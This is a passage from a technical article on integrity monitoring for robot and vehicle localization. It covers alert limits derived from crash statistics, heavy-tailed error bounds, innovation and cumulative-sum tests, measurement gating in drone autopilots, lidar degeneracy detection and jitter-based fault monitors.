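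Misleading information does no immediate harm, but it deserves an investigation. If a bound is supposed to fail only once in 100 million cases but fails during a week of test drives, the assumptions behind it are almost certainly wrong. Points just above the diagonal are near misses.

A diagram with no points below the diagonal can still miss a problem. The usual version plots one solution per second, computed from all visible satellites. If one satellite's error is larger than its stated bound, the other satellites can mask it, and a receiver that loses some of them would get a dangerous position. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) therefore plots every combination of four or more satellites, about 17 million for one day of data. In one example, the usual diagram for a test system not meant for safety-critical use had no points below the diagonal,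 but the full version showed a huge number of unsafe combinations. A robotics team can run a similar check by replaying its recordings with one sensor or one group of landmarks removed at a time.

### Requirements from crash rates and road widths

Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford introduced the method for road vehicles in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They started from the safety level of US commercial aviation, which is roughly a hundred times better than that of US roads, and worked back to how often a car's localization can be allowed to fail.

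| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fatalities per vehicle mile in US commercial aviation, 2010–2015 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Convert to fatal crashes (1.09 deaths per fatal road crash) and round down | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile |
| Assume one fatal crash per 100 failures | 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile |
| Give half to the driving software and half to the rest of the vehicle | 10⁻⁸ per mile |
| Give localization a tenth of the software's share | 10⁻⁹ per mile |
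| Convert to hours at 10 to 85 miles per hour | about 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The result is one failure in 100 million hours. This matches the target for the strictest level in the car industry's functional safety standard, but several steps in the calculation are design choices. In US data, there is one fatal crash per 172 reported crashes, but Reid and colleagues used one per 100 to be cautious. They also chose the equal split and the tenth for localization. At 85 miles per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per mile would allow 8.5 failures in 100 million hours, so the rounded hourly figure is at the strict end of the range.

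The error limits come from road standards. The largest ordinary passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long, which leaves 0.75 m on each side in a 3.6 m freeway lane. A box around the car must also fit inside a curved lane, and on the tightest interchange curve this reduces the gap to 0.72 m. Heading errors reduce the gap further because they swing the ends of the car sideways. Reid and colleagues allowed 1.5 degrees of heading error, which takes up 0.15 m and leaves 0.57 m for position error. Local streets are narrower and have much tighter turns, so a position error along the road can also put the car outside its lane.

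| For the largest passenger vehicles | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral alert limit | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Longitudinal alert limit | 1.40 m | 0.29 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 1.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Orientation alert limit | 1.5° | 0.5° |
| Lateral accuracy (95% of errors) | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

The vertical limits come from the height between stacked roads, since the car must determine which level it is on. All of these limits allow estimation error to fill the whole gap between the car and the lane line. A real car also needs room for steering error, as in the lane example, so a team that copies the 0.57 m figure should subtract its own control error first.

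*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) later revised the requirements for driver assistance, where a person supervises. It keeps the 0.72 m and 0.33 m gaps but includes map error in them, along with position and orientation error. It adds a looser limit of 1.77 m for freeway functions that only need to know which lane the car is in. It also notes that an elliptical boundary relaxes the limits somewhat compared with a box. For supervision, it draws on aviation, which permits a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per approach when a pilot can take over and 10⁻⁹ when the landing is fully automatic.

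Saleh and colleagues still cite the 2019 figures for vehicle automation, including a lateral alert limit of 0.72 m for a mid-size car on a freeway. They also write that the target risk should come from a hazard analysis that considers each dangerous outcome and its probability. A slow delivery robot on a pavement can injure someone, but there is no reason to base its target risk on airline deaths.

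Once a team has a permitted rate, it can calculate the share of failures its monitor must catch. The delivery robot from the first section fails 40 times in 1,000 hours, or 0.04 times an hour. If its hazard analysis permits one undetected failure in 1,000 hours, the monitor must catch 97.5% of failures. Under the road target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it could miss only one failure in four million. The jitter monitor that Lanegger and colleagues flew on their drone caught 51% to 58% of failures. No single monitor is likely to meet the road target at the robot's failure rate, so a car needs an estimator that fails far less often, as well as several layers of checks.

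### Why a Gaussian calculation is not enough

If the estimator's errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the permitted probability also determines how accurate the estimator has to be. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations, in either direction, once in 100 million cases. With an alert limit of 0.55 m, the standard deviation may therefore be at most 0.55 m / 5.73 = 9.6 cm. Reid and colleagues used the same factor to derive their accuracy figures. This limit covers map error as well as localization error. If the map error has a standard deviation of 5 cm and is independent of the localization error, the standard deviation of the localization error may be at most 8.2 cm.

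This calculation treats an hourly target as the probability at a single moment, but Yan and colleagues caution that the target and the probability must refer to the same event. Suppose the error takes a new, independent value once a minute. It then has 60 chances an hour to exceed the limit, and the probability each time can be at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit must therefore be at least 6.4 standard deviations, which lowers the permitted standard deviation to 8.6 cm.

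Heavy tails, meaning large errors that occur more often than a Gaussian predicts, do far more damage. For example, a lidar estimator's errors might normally have a standard deviation of 9 cm, but one estimate in 1,000 comes from a bad scan match, and its error has a standard deviation of 30 cm.

| | All errors Gaussian, 9 cm | One in 1,000 from a bad match |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard deviation | 9.0 cm | 9.0 cm |
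| 95% of errors are below | 17.6 cm | 17.7 cm |
| Errors above 0.55 m | 1 in a billion | 1 in 15,000 |
| Error exceeded once in 100 million cases | 0.52 m | 1.33 m |

Both estimators meet the 9.6 cm requirement and would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary accuracy test, but the second one's error exceeds the alert limit about 6,700 times as often as the target allows.

### Bounding the tails

Aviation engineers deal with heavy tails by overbounding. They collect measurement errors and choose a wider Gaussian that makes every large error at least as probable as it is in the data. The rest of the calculation can then use simple Gaussian formulas, and the resulting risk is an upper bound as long as the data represent real operation.

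For the lidar estimator in the table, the wider Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 23 cm to cover the tail down to a probability of one in 100 million. This raises the protection level to 1.33 m, more than twice the alert limit, so the car is never allowed to use the estimate. Yan and colleagues report the same problem in satellite navigation, where conservative Gaussian bounds on heavy-tailed errors can inflate protection levels and reduce availability. The alternative is to detect the bad matches. A monitor that missed no more than about one in 7,000 of the errors above 0.55 m would bring the estimator back within the target without widening the Gaussian.

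Steady offsets need a separate allowance, because a Gaussian centred on zero does not represent them. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed protection levels for a smoother that combines satellite and inertial data, and tested it on two drives in Hong Kong. On the first, a 22 km road route, the north-south error averaged 7.2 m but varied by only 1.4 m around that offset. A slowly changing error in the satellite ranges, such as delay in the upper atmosphere, probably caused the offset. Because of the offset, 79% of the horizontal errors exceeded three reported standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

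Hu and colleagues allowed for a bias of up to 2 m in each satellite range, and for faults in one or two satellites or whole constellations. These allowances raised the average horizontal protection level by 5.5% compared with a bound computed from the covariance alone, and reduced availability from 93.0% to 87.7%. The measured error exceeded the covariance-only bound once, so that bound had no margin left. The excess was 2 cm, which is less than the uncertainty of the reference trajectory.

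Monitoring satellite positioning is harder on roads than in the open sky. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, often several at once, whereas aviation methods mostly assume that few satellites fail together. On the second Hong Kong drive, in a dense urban canyon, 35 or 36 satellites were high enough above the horizon, but the estimator could use only about 12 on average. Alert limits are also much smaller on roads. An aircraft on a satellite-guided approach can have a vertical alert limit of 35 m, while a car on a local street has a vertical limit of 1.40 m and a lateral limit of 0.29 m.

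Without satellite signals, as indoors and in tunnels, the estimator depends on cameras, lidar and motion sensors. Their errors vary with the scene, so a bound fitted in one building may fail in another. Overbounding each lidar point separately does not help much, because thousands of points can share one error, as in the filters that Rønning and colleagues tested.

In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, a position paper on road tunnels, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) propose calling a computed bound a "candidate" until tests support it. They ask for evidence of how often the bound contains the true error, how often the system declares an unsafe estimate safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm.

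By that standard, the bounds from Hong Kong are still candidates. They held at all 1,310 valid time steps of the first drive and all 1,241 of the second. But the errors changed so slowly that these steps were equivalent to only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and direction. So at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 7% in the best case and 32% in the worst, while the permitted risk was one in ten million. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their results as consistency checks.

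### How accuracy increases availability

A more accurate estimator can justify a smaller protection level, which may let the vehicle operate where it previously had to stop. Suppose a car's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 12 cm on one stretch of road. The protection level there is 0.69 m, above the 0.55 m limit. Reducing the standard deviation to 9.5 cm lowers the protection level to 0.54 m, so the car can operate on the whole stretch. The same improvement adds no availability on a road where the protection level was already below the limit, at 0.40 m.

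The reported covariance has to reflect the real accuracy. Estimators A and B on the corridor robot are both wrong by 2 cm, but A reports a standard deviation of 2 cm and B reports 2 mm. At 5.73 standard deviations, A's protection level is 11.5 cm and B's is 1.1 cm. B would have excellent availability, but all its points would lie below the diagonal of the Stanford diagram because its error exceeds its protection level.

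On the Hong Kong drives, Hu and colleagues compared their smoother with positions from satellites alone, using a horizontal alert limit of 15 m.

| | Typical horizontal error (root mean square) | Average protection level | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road route, satellites alone | 8.0 m | 42.9 m | 0% |
| Road route, with inertial data | 7.9 m | 12.9 m | 87.7% |
| Urban canyon, satellites alone | 15.1 m | 192.9 m | 0% |
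| Urban canyon, with inertial data | 5.0 m | 26.0 m | 20.8% |

The error and the protection level both fell in the urban canyon, but on the road route the protection level fell by 70% while the error hardly changed. Inertial data limit how far a faulty satellite can shift the estimate, which can lower the protection level even when no satellite is faulty. The two systems used different risk models, however, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from the inertial data. Whatever the cause, average error is a poor guide to how much availability an improvement will add.

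A team can estimate that gain from the protection levels it has recorded. On the road route, availability was 3.5% with an alert limit of 10 m, 87.7% with 15 m and 98.7% with 20 m. Shrinking every protection level by a quarter has the same effect as raising the limit from 15 m to 20 m, so it would increase availability from 87.7% to 98.7%. With a 10 m limit, shrinking them by a third would increase availability from 3.5% to 87.7%. In the urban canyon, even shrinking them to a quarter of their present size would give only 79% availability with a 15 m limit, because the system had no position or no valid protection level 17% of the time.

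## Monitors that watch a single estimator

The monitors that need the fewest resources use only what one estimator already produces, without a second estimator or a reference trajectory. They can check the estimator's innovations, the shape of the scene around the vehicle, or the velocity signal that the estimator sends to the rest of the software. These signals respond to different failures, but an error that grows slowly enough can go undetected in all of them.

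### Testing the innovations

When the trolley stood in front of the corridor robot's door, the innovation was 1.1 m, while the filter's own figures implied about 0.15 m. An innovation test makes this comparison at every update. The innovation contains the error of the prediction and the error of the measurement. If the two are independent, their variances add up to S = P⁻ + R. Dividing the squared innovation by this sum gives the normalized innovation squared (NIS):

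NIS = ν² / S

For the trolley, the NIS is 1.1² / 0.0225, or about 54. When a sensor measures several quantities at once, ν becomes a vector and S a matrix:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

The matrix H converts a state into the measurement the sensor should return in that state. The NIS has the same form as the NEES from the offline test, but it does not use the true position, so the vehicle can compute it while driving.

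If the errors are Gaussian with zero mean and the covariances are right, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per measured quantity. 99% of the values are then below 6.63 for one quantity, 9.21 for two, and 11.34 for three. Brumback and Srinath published a chi-square test for faults in Kalman filters in 1987, and filters still commonly use such tests to screen measurements.

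A single test misses moderate faults. Suppose the innovation is 1.2 m and its expected standard deviation is 0.5 m. The NIS is (1.2 / 0.5)² = 5.76, which is below the 99% limit of 6.63, so the measurement passes. A healthy filter produces an innovation at least this large in about 1.6% of updates, so a single one is weak evidence of a fault. The 95% limit of 3.84 would catch it but would also flag one good measurement in twenty, or one every two seconds at ten updates per second.

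The limits are valid only if S is correct. If the engineer's settings make the expected standard deviation 1 m when it should be 0.5 m, the same innovation has a NIS of only 1.44. If the settings make it too small, the test flags good measurements. Before using a limit of 6.63, a team should use recordings of normal operation to check that the NIS averages about 1 and exceeds 6.63 in about 1% of updates.

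### Accumulating evidence over many updates

Most faults last longer than one update, so a monitor can combine evidence from several updates. In a consistent filter, successive innovations are independent, and the sum of the last N values of the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Ten innovations of 0.8 m, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 m, each have a NIS of 2.56 and pass individually. Their sum is 25.6, which exceeds the 99% limit of 23.2 for ten updates.

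Squaring discards the sign of each innovation. A monitor that averages the signed innovations is more sensitive to a steady offset, because random innovations tend to cancel and an offset does not. The average of ten innovations has a standard deviation of 0.16 m, so its 99% limit is 0.41 m. The sum of their squares reaches its limit only when the steady innovation is 0.76 m.

A cumulative-sum test does not need a fixed window. At each update it adds the innovation, divided by its expected standard deviation, to a running total g and subtracts a small allowance a:

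g ← max(0, g + ν/√S − a)

Random innovations keep returning the total to zero, while an offset larger than the allowance makes it climb until it crosses a threshold. A second total, computed with the sign of the innovations reversed, detects offsets in the other direction.

These tests can detect a slow drift that single innovations do not reveal. Suppose a sensor develops a bias that grows by 0.05 m per update, and the filter has a constant gain of 0.2. Each correction moves the estimate by 0.2 times the innovation, so the estimate follows the bias. Once the innovation reaches 0.25 m, each correction is 0.05 m, which matches the growth of the bias, so the innovation stays at 0.25 m. The table leaves out random noise and assumes the predictions are otherwise perfect.

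| Update | Measurement bias | Innovation | NIS | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 | 0.01 m |
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0.22 m | 0.20 | 0.32 m |
| 50 | 2.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 | 2.30 m |
| 200 | 10.00 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 | 9.80 m |

The position error grows without limit while the NIS stays far below 6.63. With random noise included, the NIS would average 1.25 instead of 1, and very few individual values would look suspicious. The next table shows when the drift alone would bring each test to its limit.

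| Test | Updates until the limit | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|
| Single NIS, 99% limit | Never | Unlimited |
| Sum of the NIS over 200 updates, 99% limit | About 205 | 10 m |
| Average of 30 signed innovations, 99% limit | 34 | 1.5 m |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 0.25, threshold 8 | 40 | 1.8 m |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 0.25, threshold 20 | 88 | 4.2 m |

The higher threshold delays the alarm by 48 updates and allows 2.4 m of extra error, but it makes false alarms much rarer. When the test covers both directions, a healthy filter would cross a threshold of 8 about once in 370 updates and a threshold of 20 about once in 160,000. If the alert limit is 0.55 m, as in the lane example, none of these tests raises the alarm in time.

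### Errors hidden in bias estimates

The cumulative sum works here because this simple filter lags behind the drift and leaves a steady innovation of 0.25 m. An estimator that also estimates velocity and sensor biases can follow a drift without lagging. Lanegger and colleagues warn that such an estimator can shift its bias estimates until conflicting measurements appear to agree.

Suppose a drone is hovering, but moving objects in its camera image make it appear to accelerate sideways at 0.05 m/s². The accelerometer measures no such acceleration, but the estimator can reconcile the two by changing its estimate of the accelerometer bias by the same amount. The innovations then shrink towards zero and the cumulative sum stops climbing. The covariance also stays small because the filter computes it from the noise settings and the geometry. After ten seconds, the velocity estimate is wrong by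 0.5 m/s and the position estimate by 2.5 m. If the camera then drops out for another ten seconds, the wrong velocity and bias add 7.5 m to the position error.

Lanegger and colleagues illustrate the result with a flight using RoVIO, an estimator that combines a camera with an inertial unit. They provoked failures by moving fast enough to blur the images and by flying towards featureless surfaces. Along one axis, the true position stayed mostly within three reported standard deviations of the estimate. Along the other two, it left that range about 60 and 120 seconds into the flight, as the estimate first drifted and later diverged. The reported covariance was therefore too small. The biases plausibly explain this failure, but the paper does not plot the bias estimates, so it does not confirm the cause.

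A monitor can also watch the bias estimates themselves, since the bias of a real sensor usually changes slowly. An older version of the open-source drone autopilot PX4 caps its accelerometer bias estimate at 0.4 m/s², according to PX4's *estimator::parameters Struct Reference*. It also stops updating the bias when the drone accelerates at more than 25 m/s² or rotates faster than 3 rad/s. The cap would not stop the hovering drone's error, which is only an eighth as large. A tighter check would compare the estimated bias and its rate of change with values from normal flights of the same vehicle.

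### Rejecting surprising measurements

Many filters use the innovation test as a gate that discards any measurement whose innovation is too large. If the prediction is wrong, the gate can discard a correct measurement, as the software of ispace's lunar lander did.

An overconfident filter is especially likely to make this mistake. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels spin on a wet patch and the estimate ends up 0.6 m ahead of the robot. The next range reading is correct, but a 99% gate accepts innovations only up to 0.39 m, so the filter discards it. Every step without a correction adds 0.01 m² to the predicted variance, which widens the gate. The filter rejects four correct readings, then accepts the fifth and recovers.

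If the engineer had set the motion error to 1 cm per step instead of 10 cm, the gate would start at 0.14 m and widen so slowly that the filter would reject about 510 correct readings in a row. At half a metre per step, the robot would drive about 250 m down the corridor on a wrong estimate. Its reported standard deviation would be only about 23 cm at the end.

In the older PX4 version, the gate is 5 standard deviations for satellite position, satellite velocity and barometric height, 3 for the magnetometer, and 2.6 for heading. A Gaussian innovation exceeds 5 standard deviations only about once in 1.7 million cases, so the filter rarely discards a good satellite reading by chance, but it also accepts fairly large errors. The assumed standard deviation of each satellite position is at least 0.5 m, so an innovation of up to 2.5 m always passes.

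The current documentation from PX4 still expresses gates in standard deviations, with a separate setting for each type of measurement. The autopilot also logs a test ratio, which is the innovation divided by its limit, so a value above 1 means rejection. The documentation describes two cases in which a correct measurement can fail the test:

- When a drone climbs along a slope at a constant height above the ground, its range finder reads the same distance throughout. The accelerometers register the climb, so the two disagree, and the filter rejects the range finder.
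- When strong vibration corrupts the accelerometer readings, the estimated height drifts, and the filter rejects the barometer. PX4 recommends better vibration isolation first. Doubling the gate and raising the assumed accelerometer noise also help, but they make the filter more sensitive to errors in the barometer and in the satellite velocity.

PX4 limits how long its filter can reject measurements, so that it doesn't reject correct measurements forever. If the range finder is the active height source, the filter resets its height to the range reading after 5 seconds of disagreement. If other height sources are active, the filter declares the range finder faulty and continues with them.

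The operator chooses between two modes for satellite positioning. Automatic mode, the default, is designed for a satellite signal that is generally reliable. If the filter has rejected the signal for a long time and no other position source is available, it resets the position to the signal. If the operator enables satellite positioning mid-flight and the signal is faulty, the drone adopts the faulty position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous". Dead-reckoning mode avoids such resets while the drone has other position or velocity sources. It rejects the faulty signal, but it also labels a valid signal as faulty if the estimate has drifted too far from it. Neither mode can detect a faulty signal at start-up, because the filter has no earlier position to compare it with.

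ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, uses similar rules. According to its *EKF Failsafe*, the filter ignores satellite readings outside the gate but resets to them if the disagreement lasts, usually after about 7 seconds. An operator can instead choose to clip large innovations to the edge of the gate. With a gate of 3 m and a gain of 0.2, for example, an innovation of 10 m would move the estimate by 0.6 m with clipping, 2 m without a gate, and not at all with rejection. Clipping keeps the filter from ignoring the satellites altogether, but it also lets a false signal pull the estimate away step by step.

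Some filters reduce the weight of a doubtful measurement before computing the innovation. *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Asil and Nasibov, 2025) describes a filter that computes a confidence score from signs of poor image quality, such as motion blur and sudden changes in brightness, and raises the assumed camera noise when the score is low. The complete estimator, which also changes how the filter computes orientation, improved position accuracy by an average of 49% in difficult drone recordings. Such weighting can prevent some failures, but it does not warn the vehicle when the remaining sensors are too poor for the task.

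A gate does not warn the vehicle either. It accepts or rejects each measurement individually, and once it has removed the large innovations, the remaining ones look normal. A monitor should therefore use the innovations from before the gate, or count the rejections. ArduPilot's failsafe monitors test ratios for position, velocity and compass, and triggers when two of them stay above a threshold for one second. *EKF2 Estimation System*, ArduPilot's page on an older filter, gives values below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors. The suggested failsafe thresholds are between 0.6 and 1.0. A low threshold can trigger a landing during aggressive manoeuvres, while a high one lets the drone fly further off course before the failsafe triggers.

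### Reading the scene's geometry

In a long smooth tunnel, a lidar scan fits the map equally well at many positions along the axis. The innovations stay small even if the estimate slides several metres forward, so an innovation test doesn't detect the error. A monitor can instead use the shape of the scene to compute the directions in which the scan determines position.

Most lidar estimators use a version of the iterative closest point (ICP) method. The software pairs each scan point with the nearest surface in the map, moves the scan to reduce the distances, and repeats until the scan stops moving. For a point at position p, matched to a surface with unit normal n (the direction perpendicular to the surface), a small shift t and a small rotation ω change the distance by

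n · t + (p × n) · ω

The information matrix collects the squares and products of these coefficients over all points:

H = Σ a aᵀ, where a = (p × n, n)

Its eigenvectors are directions of motion, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the points resist motion in that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that the scan could move that way without changing any distance. (This H is unrelated to the measurement matrix in the innovation test.)

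For example, a straight square tunnel might have 500 matched points on the side walls and 500 on the floor and ceiling. For shifts without rotation, the matrix reduces to the sum of n nᵀ. The side walls contribute 500 in the sideways direction, and the floor and ceiling contribute 500 in the vertical direction. No surface faces along the tunnel, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and its eigenvector points along the tunnel's axis. If each distance has an independent error of 2 cm, the computed standard deviation is 2 cm / √500 = 0.9 mm sideways and vertically, and infinite along the tunnel.

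Real software estimates the normals from noisy points, so they never point exactly sideways. If each normal tilts by 2 degrees towards one end of the tunnel or the other, 1,000 points add a false 1.2 to the smallest eigenvalue. The computed standard deviation along the axis drops from infinity to 1.8 cm, although the walls still provide no information about position along it.

Zhang, Kaess and Singh introduced the standard eigenvalue test in 2016. It declares a direction degenerate when its eigenvalue is below a threshold, and leaves the initial guess unchanged in that direction. The threshold is hard to choose because eigenvalues grow with the number of points. With 100,000 points, the false eigenvalue in the square tunnel would be 122. In *X-ICP* (2022), Tuna, Nubert and colleagues used a threshold of 120 for this test in most of their comparisons. At that threshold, the test would treat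 the tunnel as well determined.

### Localizability-aware registration

X-ICP measures how much each point contributes to each direction. For shifts, the contribution is the cosine of the angle between the point's normal and the direction, from 0 for a surface parallel to it to 1 for a surface facing it directly. The software first discards contributions too small to distinguish from noise, which are those below 0.17 for a 16-beam lidar. In the square tunnel, a normal tilted by 2 degrees contributes only 0.035 along the axis, so the software discards this false information. It then computes two sums, one of all the remaining contributions and one of only those above 0.71, which come from surfaces within 45 degrees of facing the direction.

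| Class | Condition | Effect on the pose |
|---|---|---|
| Localizable | All contributions total at least 250, or the strong ones at least 180 | Normal update |
| Partially localizable | All contributions total at least 180, or the strong ones at least 35 | Update computed from the most informative points only |
| Not localizable | Neither condition holds | Initial guess stays unchanged in this direction |

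If the square tunnel had a recess with 50 points facing along the axis, the axis would count as partially localizable, and the software would compute the movement from those points. With only 20 such points, it would keep the initial guess.

Tuna and colleagues tested the method on a legged robot that walked 522 m through an abandoned Swiss mine with a 16-beam lidar. The initial guess came from the robot's leg sensors, which were unreliable because its feet kept slipping on sharp rocks and rails.

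| Method | Mean position error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| X-ICP | 2.1 m | 0.3 m |
| X-ICP with two classes, checked once per scan | 2.3 m | 5.3 m |
| Eigenvalue test | 3.4 m | 6.4 m |
| Eigenvalue test with an automatic threshold | 5.8 m | 24.2 m |

The automatic threshold did worst because it classified too many directions as degenerate, so the robot relied on its slipping feet where the lidar could have located it. False alarms in a degeneracy monitor can therefore increase position error. When Tuna and colleagues repeated the mine run with a 128-beam lidar, the fixed eigenvalue threshold no longer flagged the tunnel. The robot still finished without substantial drift, probably because the denser scans captured small irregularities in the walls.

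X-ICP kept the same three class limits in every test, but the noise cut-off had to rise from 0.17 to 0.5 for the noisier 128-beam sensor. The method keeps the initial guess in any direction that is not localizable, so the registration fails if that guess is badly wrong. *Informed, Constrained, Aligned* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2024) later compared several ways of restricting the update, using recordings from a legged robot, a walking excavator and a handheld lidar. The paper concluded that a system without a reliable outside estimate has to act on the degeneracy within the registration itself. Soft restrictions sometimes worked better than hard ones in complex scenes, but only after careful tuning.

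### Newer degeneracy tests

Shifts and rotations have different units, so their eigenvalues are not directly comparable. Measuring the tunnel in centimetres instead of metres can change which direction has the smallest eigenvalue. X-ICP avoids this problem by analysing shifts and rotations separately. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (Papais, Zhao and Barfoot, 2026) puts the two parts of the matrix on a common scale and then compares each eigenvalue with the largest one.

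*Degenerate in Whose Frame?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a circular tunnel, that even a rescaled test can depend on which point of the vehicle the software uses as its origin. Such a tunnel leaves two motions undetermined: sliding along the centreline and rotating about it. The rotation leaves the origin in place if the origin is on the centreline, but moves it sideways if it is a metre to one side, so a detector that reports each axis separately flags a different set of axes.

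Zhang and colleagues instead compare the change in the point-to-surface distances with the total movement of the points. The result is the fraction of the movement that the scan can detect. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the units, the origin or the number of points. They treat a direction as degenerate when the fraction is below 0.01. The table shows the result of each measure for the square tunnel, where the scan contains no information along the axis.

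| Measure along the tunnel | 1,000 points | 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1.2 | 122 |
| Standard deviation computed from it | 1.8 cm | 1.8 mm |
| X-ICP contributions above the noise cut-off | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of movement detected | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

Moving the origin by half a metre changed the plain eigenvalue test's yes-or-no verdict in about 1% of 365 pairs of scans from four public recordings, but it changed the resulting position correction by more than a millimetre in 70% of them. The median change was 4 mm and the maximum was 87 cm. With the fraction, neither the verdict nor the correction changed. Zhang and colleagues measured single corrections and did not test whether the differences add up over a whole drive.

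All of these tests analyse one fixed set of matches between points and surfaces. *LiLi* (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl, 2026) instead nudges the aligned scan and reruns the registration, which can then match the points to different surfaces. If the scan returns to its original pose, the scene determines that pose. If it settles somewhere else and fits equally well, the difference between the two poses shows which motion the scene leaves undetermined. The software repeats this with three different nudges, each just large enough to shift a typical point onto a neighbouring match.

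A wheeled robot drove through a curved 260 m tunnel, using its wheel sensors for any direction that the lidar could not determine. On a single pass, the position error was 0.29 m with LiLi and 0.37 m with the eigenvalue test. On a 430 m round trip, the eigenvalue test missed the degeneracy at the cluttered entrance. The resulting error corrupted the map, and the estimator never recovered. With LiLi, the robot completed the trip with an error of 0.54 m. This is strong evidence that rematching can help in clutter, but it comes from two runs in one tunnel. The extra registrations also take computing time, and LiLi can report false degeneracies in highly repetitive surroundings.

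The covariance can be wrong even in a well-determined scene. An outdated map or a timing error between sensors can make the estimate wrong while every eigenvalue stays large, and degeneracy explained almost none of the overconfidence in the lidar filters that Rønning and colleagues tested. Good wheel sensors can also keep the estimate accurate through a short tunnel, even though the scene is degenerate. An alarm should therefore also depend on how far the vehicle has travelled since the lidar last determined the missing direction, and on how quickly the other sensors drift.

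### Looking for jitter in the output

Some estimators do not provide internal data such as innovations and scan matches. The monitor that Lanegger and colleagues tested on recorded drone flights needs only the estimated velocity. When a camera and an inertial unit disagree, the estimator's corrections tend to make the estimated velocity jump back and forth. A drone's mass prevents it from changing velocity that quickly, so rapid jitter in the estimate suggests a fault.

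The monitor divides the last second of velocity estimates into overlapping segments, computes each segment's power at each frequency, and averages the results to get a smoother spectrum. It then adds up the power above a cut-off frequency and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Most of the power was below 3 Hz in both good and faulty estimates, because the drone's real motion is slow. Only the faulty estimates showed a marked increase in power above 10 Hz.

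The best cut-off was 10 Hz for RoVIO and 25 Hz for both the lidar estimator DLIO and a radar estimator. With a single cut-off of 4 Hz for all three, the monitor caught 50% of the failures, and 78% of its alarms were correct. Tuning on labelled failures is often impractical, so Lanegger and colleagues also tuned the monitor on healthy flight data alone. They placed the cut-off where the power left in healthy estimates was 0.5% of the usual total for that speed, and chose the threshold that 1.5% of the healthy data exceeded.

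| Estimator | Failures caught, tuned on labelled failures | Alarms correct | Failures caught, healthy data only | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO (lidar) | 58% | 84% | 57% | 86% |
| Radar estimator | 51% | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| RoVIO (camera) | 60% | 71% | 45% | 84% |

The 51% to 58% coverage reported in the paper's summary comes from thresholds tuned on labelled failures, and RoVIO is slightly above that range in the detailed results. For DLIO and the radar estimator, thresholds tuned on healthy data gave almost the same coverage. This makes the method practical for a team with few recorded failures, although a false alarm rate of 1.5% means that it wrongly flags several hundred tenth-of-a-second intervals in an hour of healthy flight.

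The thresholds may not work for faster flight. The 23 minutes of recordings are mostly of slow motion, averaging 0.14 m/s in the healthy data, and even healthy estimates have more high-frequency power at higher speeds. RoVIO's best threshold was nearly a hundred times lower than the other two estimators', so ordinary fast manoeuvres could easily push its healthy estimates above it.

On a separate RoVIO flight with a reference trajectory, the monitor classified 85% of the time windows correctly. It responded to the drift at about 60 seconds and the divergence at about 120 seconds, but it also raised false alarms around take-off, when the position was accurate but the bias estimates had probably not settled. The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the flight was healthy, since on the 23 minutes of recordings a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92%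 of the time.

Smooth drift and complete sensor dropouts cause little jitter, and Lanegger and colleagues name both as weaknesses. RoVIO tends to degrade gradually, which probably explains its lower coverage with the healthy-data threshold. The sensor bias that grows by 0.05 m per update would be just as hard to detect. At ten updates per second, it adds a constant 0.5 m/s to the apparent velocity, which looks like ordinary motion and has no power above the cut-off. The bias also leaves the shape of the scene unchanged, and if the estimator absorbs it into a velocity or bias estimate, the innovations shrink too. Detecting it then requires a position measurement from a source without the same drift.

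## Comparing independent solutions and bounding the error

Comparing an estimator's position with one from another source can reveal drift that cannot be detected from the estimator's own data. Satellite navigation has well-developed methods for such comparisons. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock offset. Four satellites are enough for a solution, and each additional satellite provides a check on the rest.

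Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this redundancy to detect faulty signals without outside help. Civil aviation has long used it to detect satellite clock and orbit errors and atmospheric disturbances, according to Inside GNSS's *Are RAIM and Advanced RAIM useful for applications*. The same calculation works for any estimator with more measurements than it needs.

### Checking the residuals

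*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on the current form of the method, starts with two measurements of the same position, 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate is their average, 5. But the difference between two fault-free measurements has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so a difference of 10 is about seven standard deviations. At least one measurement is almost certainly faulty, though the readings don't show which. If both had the same fault, they would agree, and comparing them would not reveal it.

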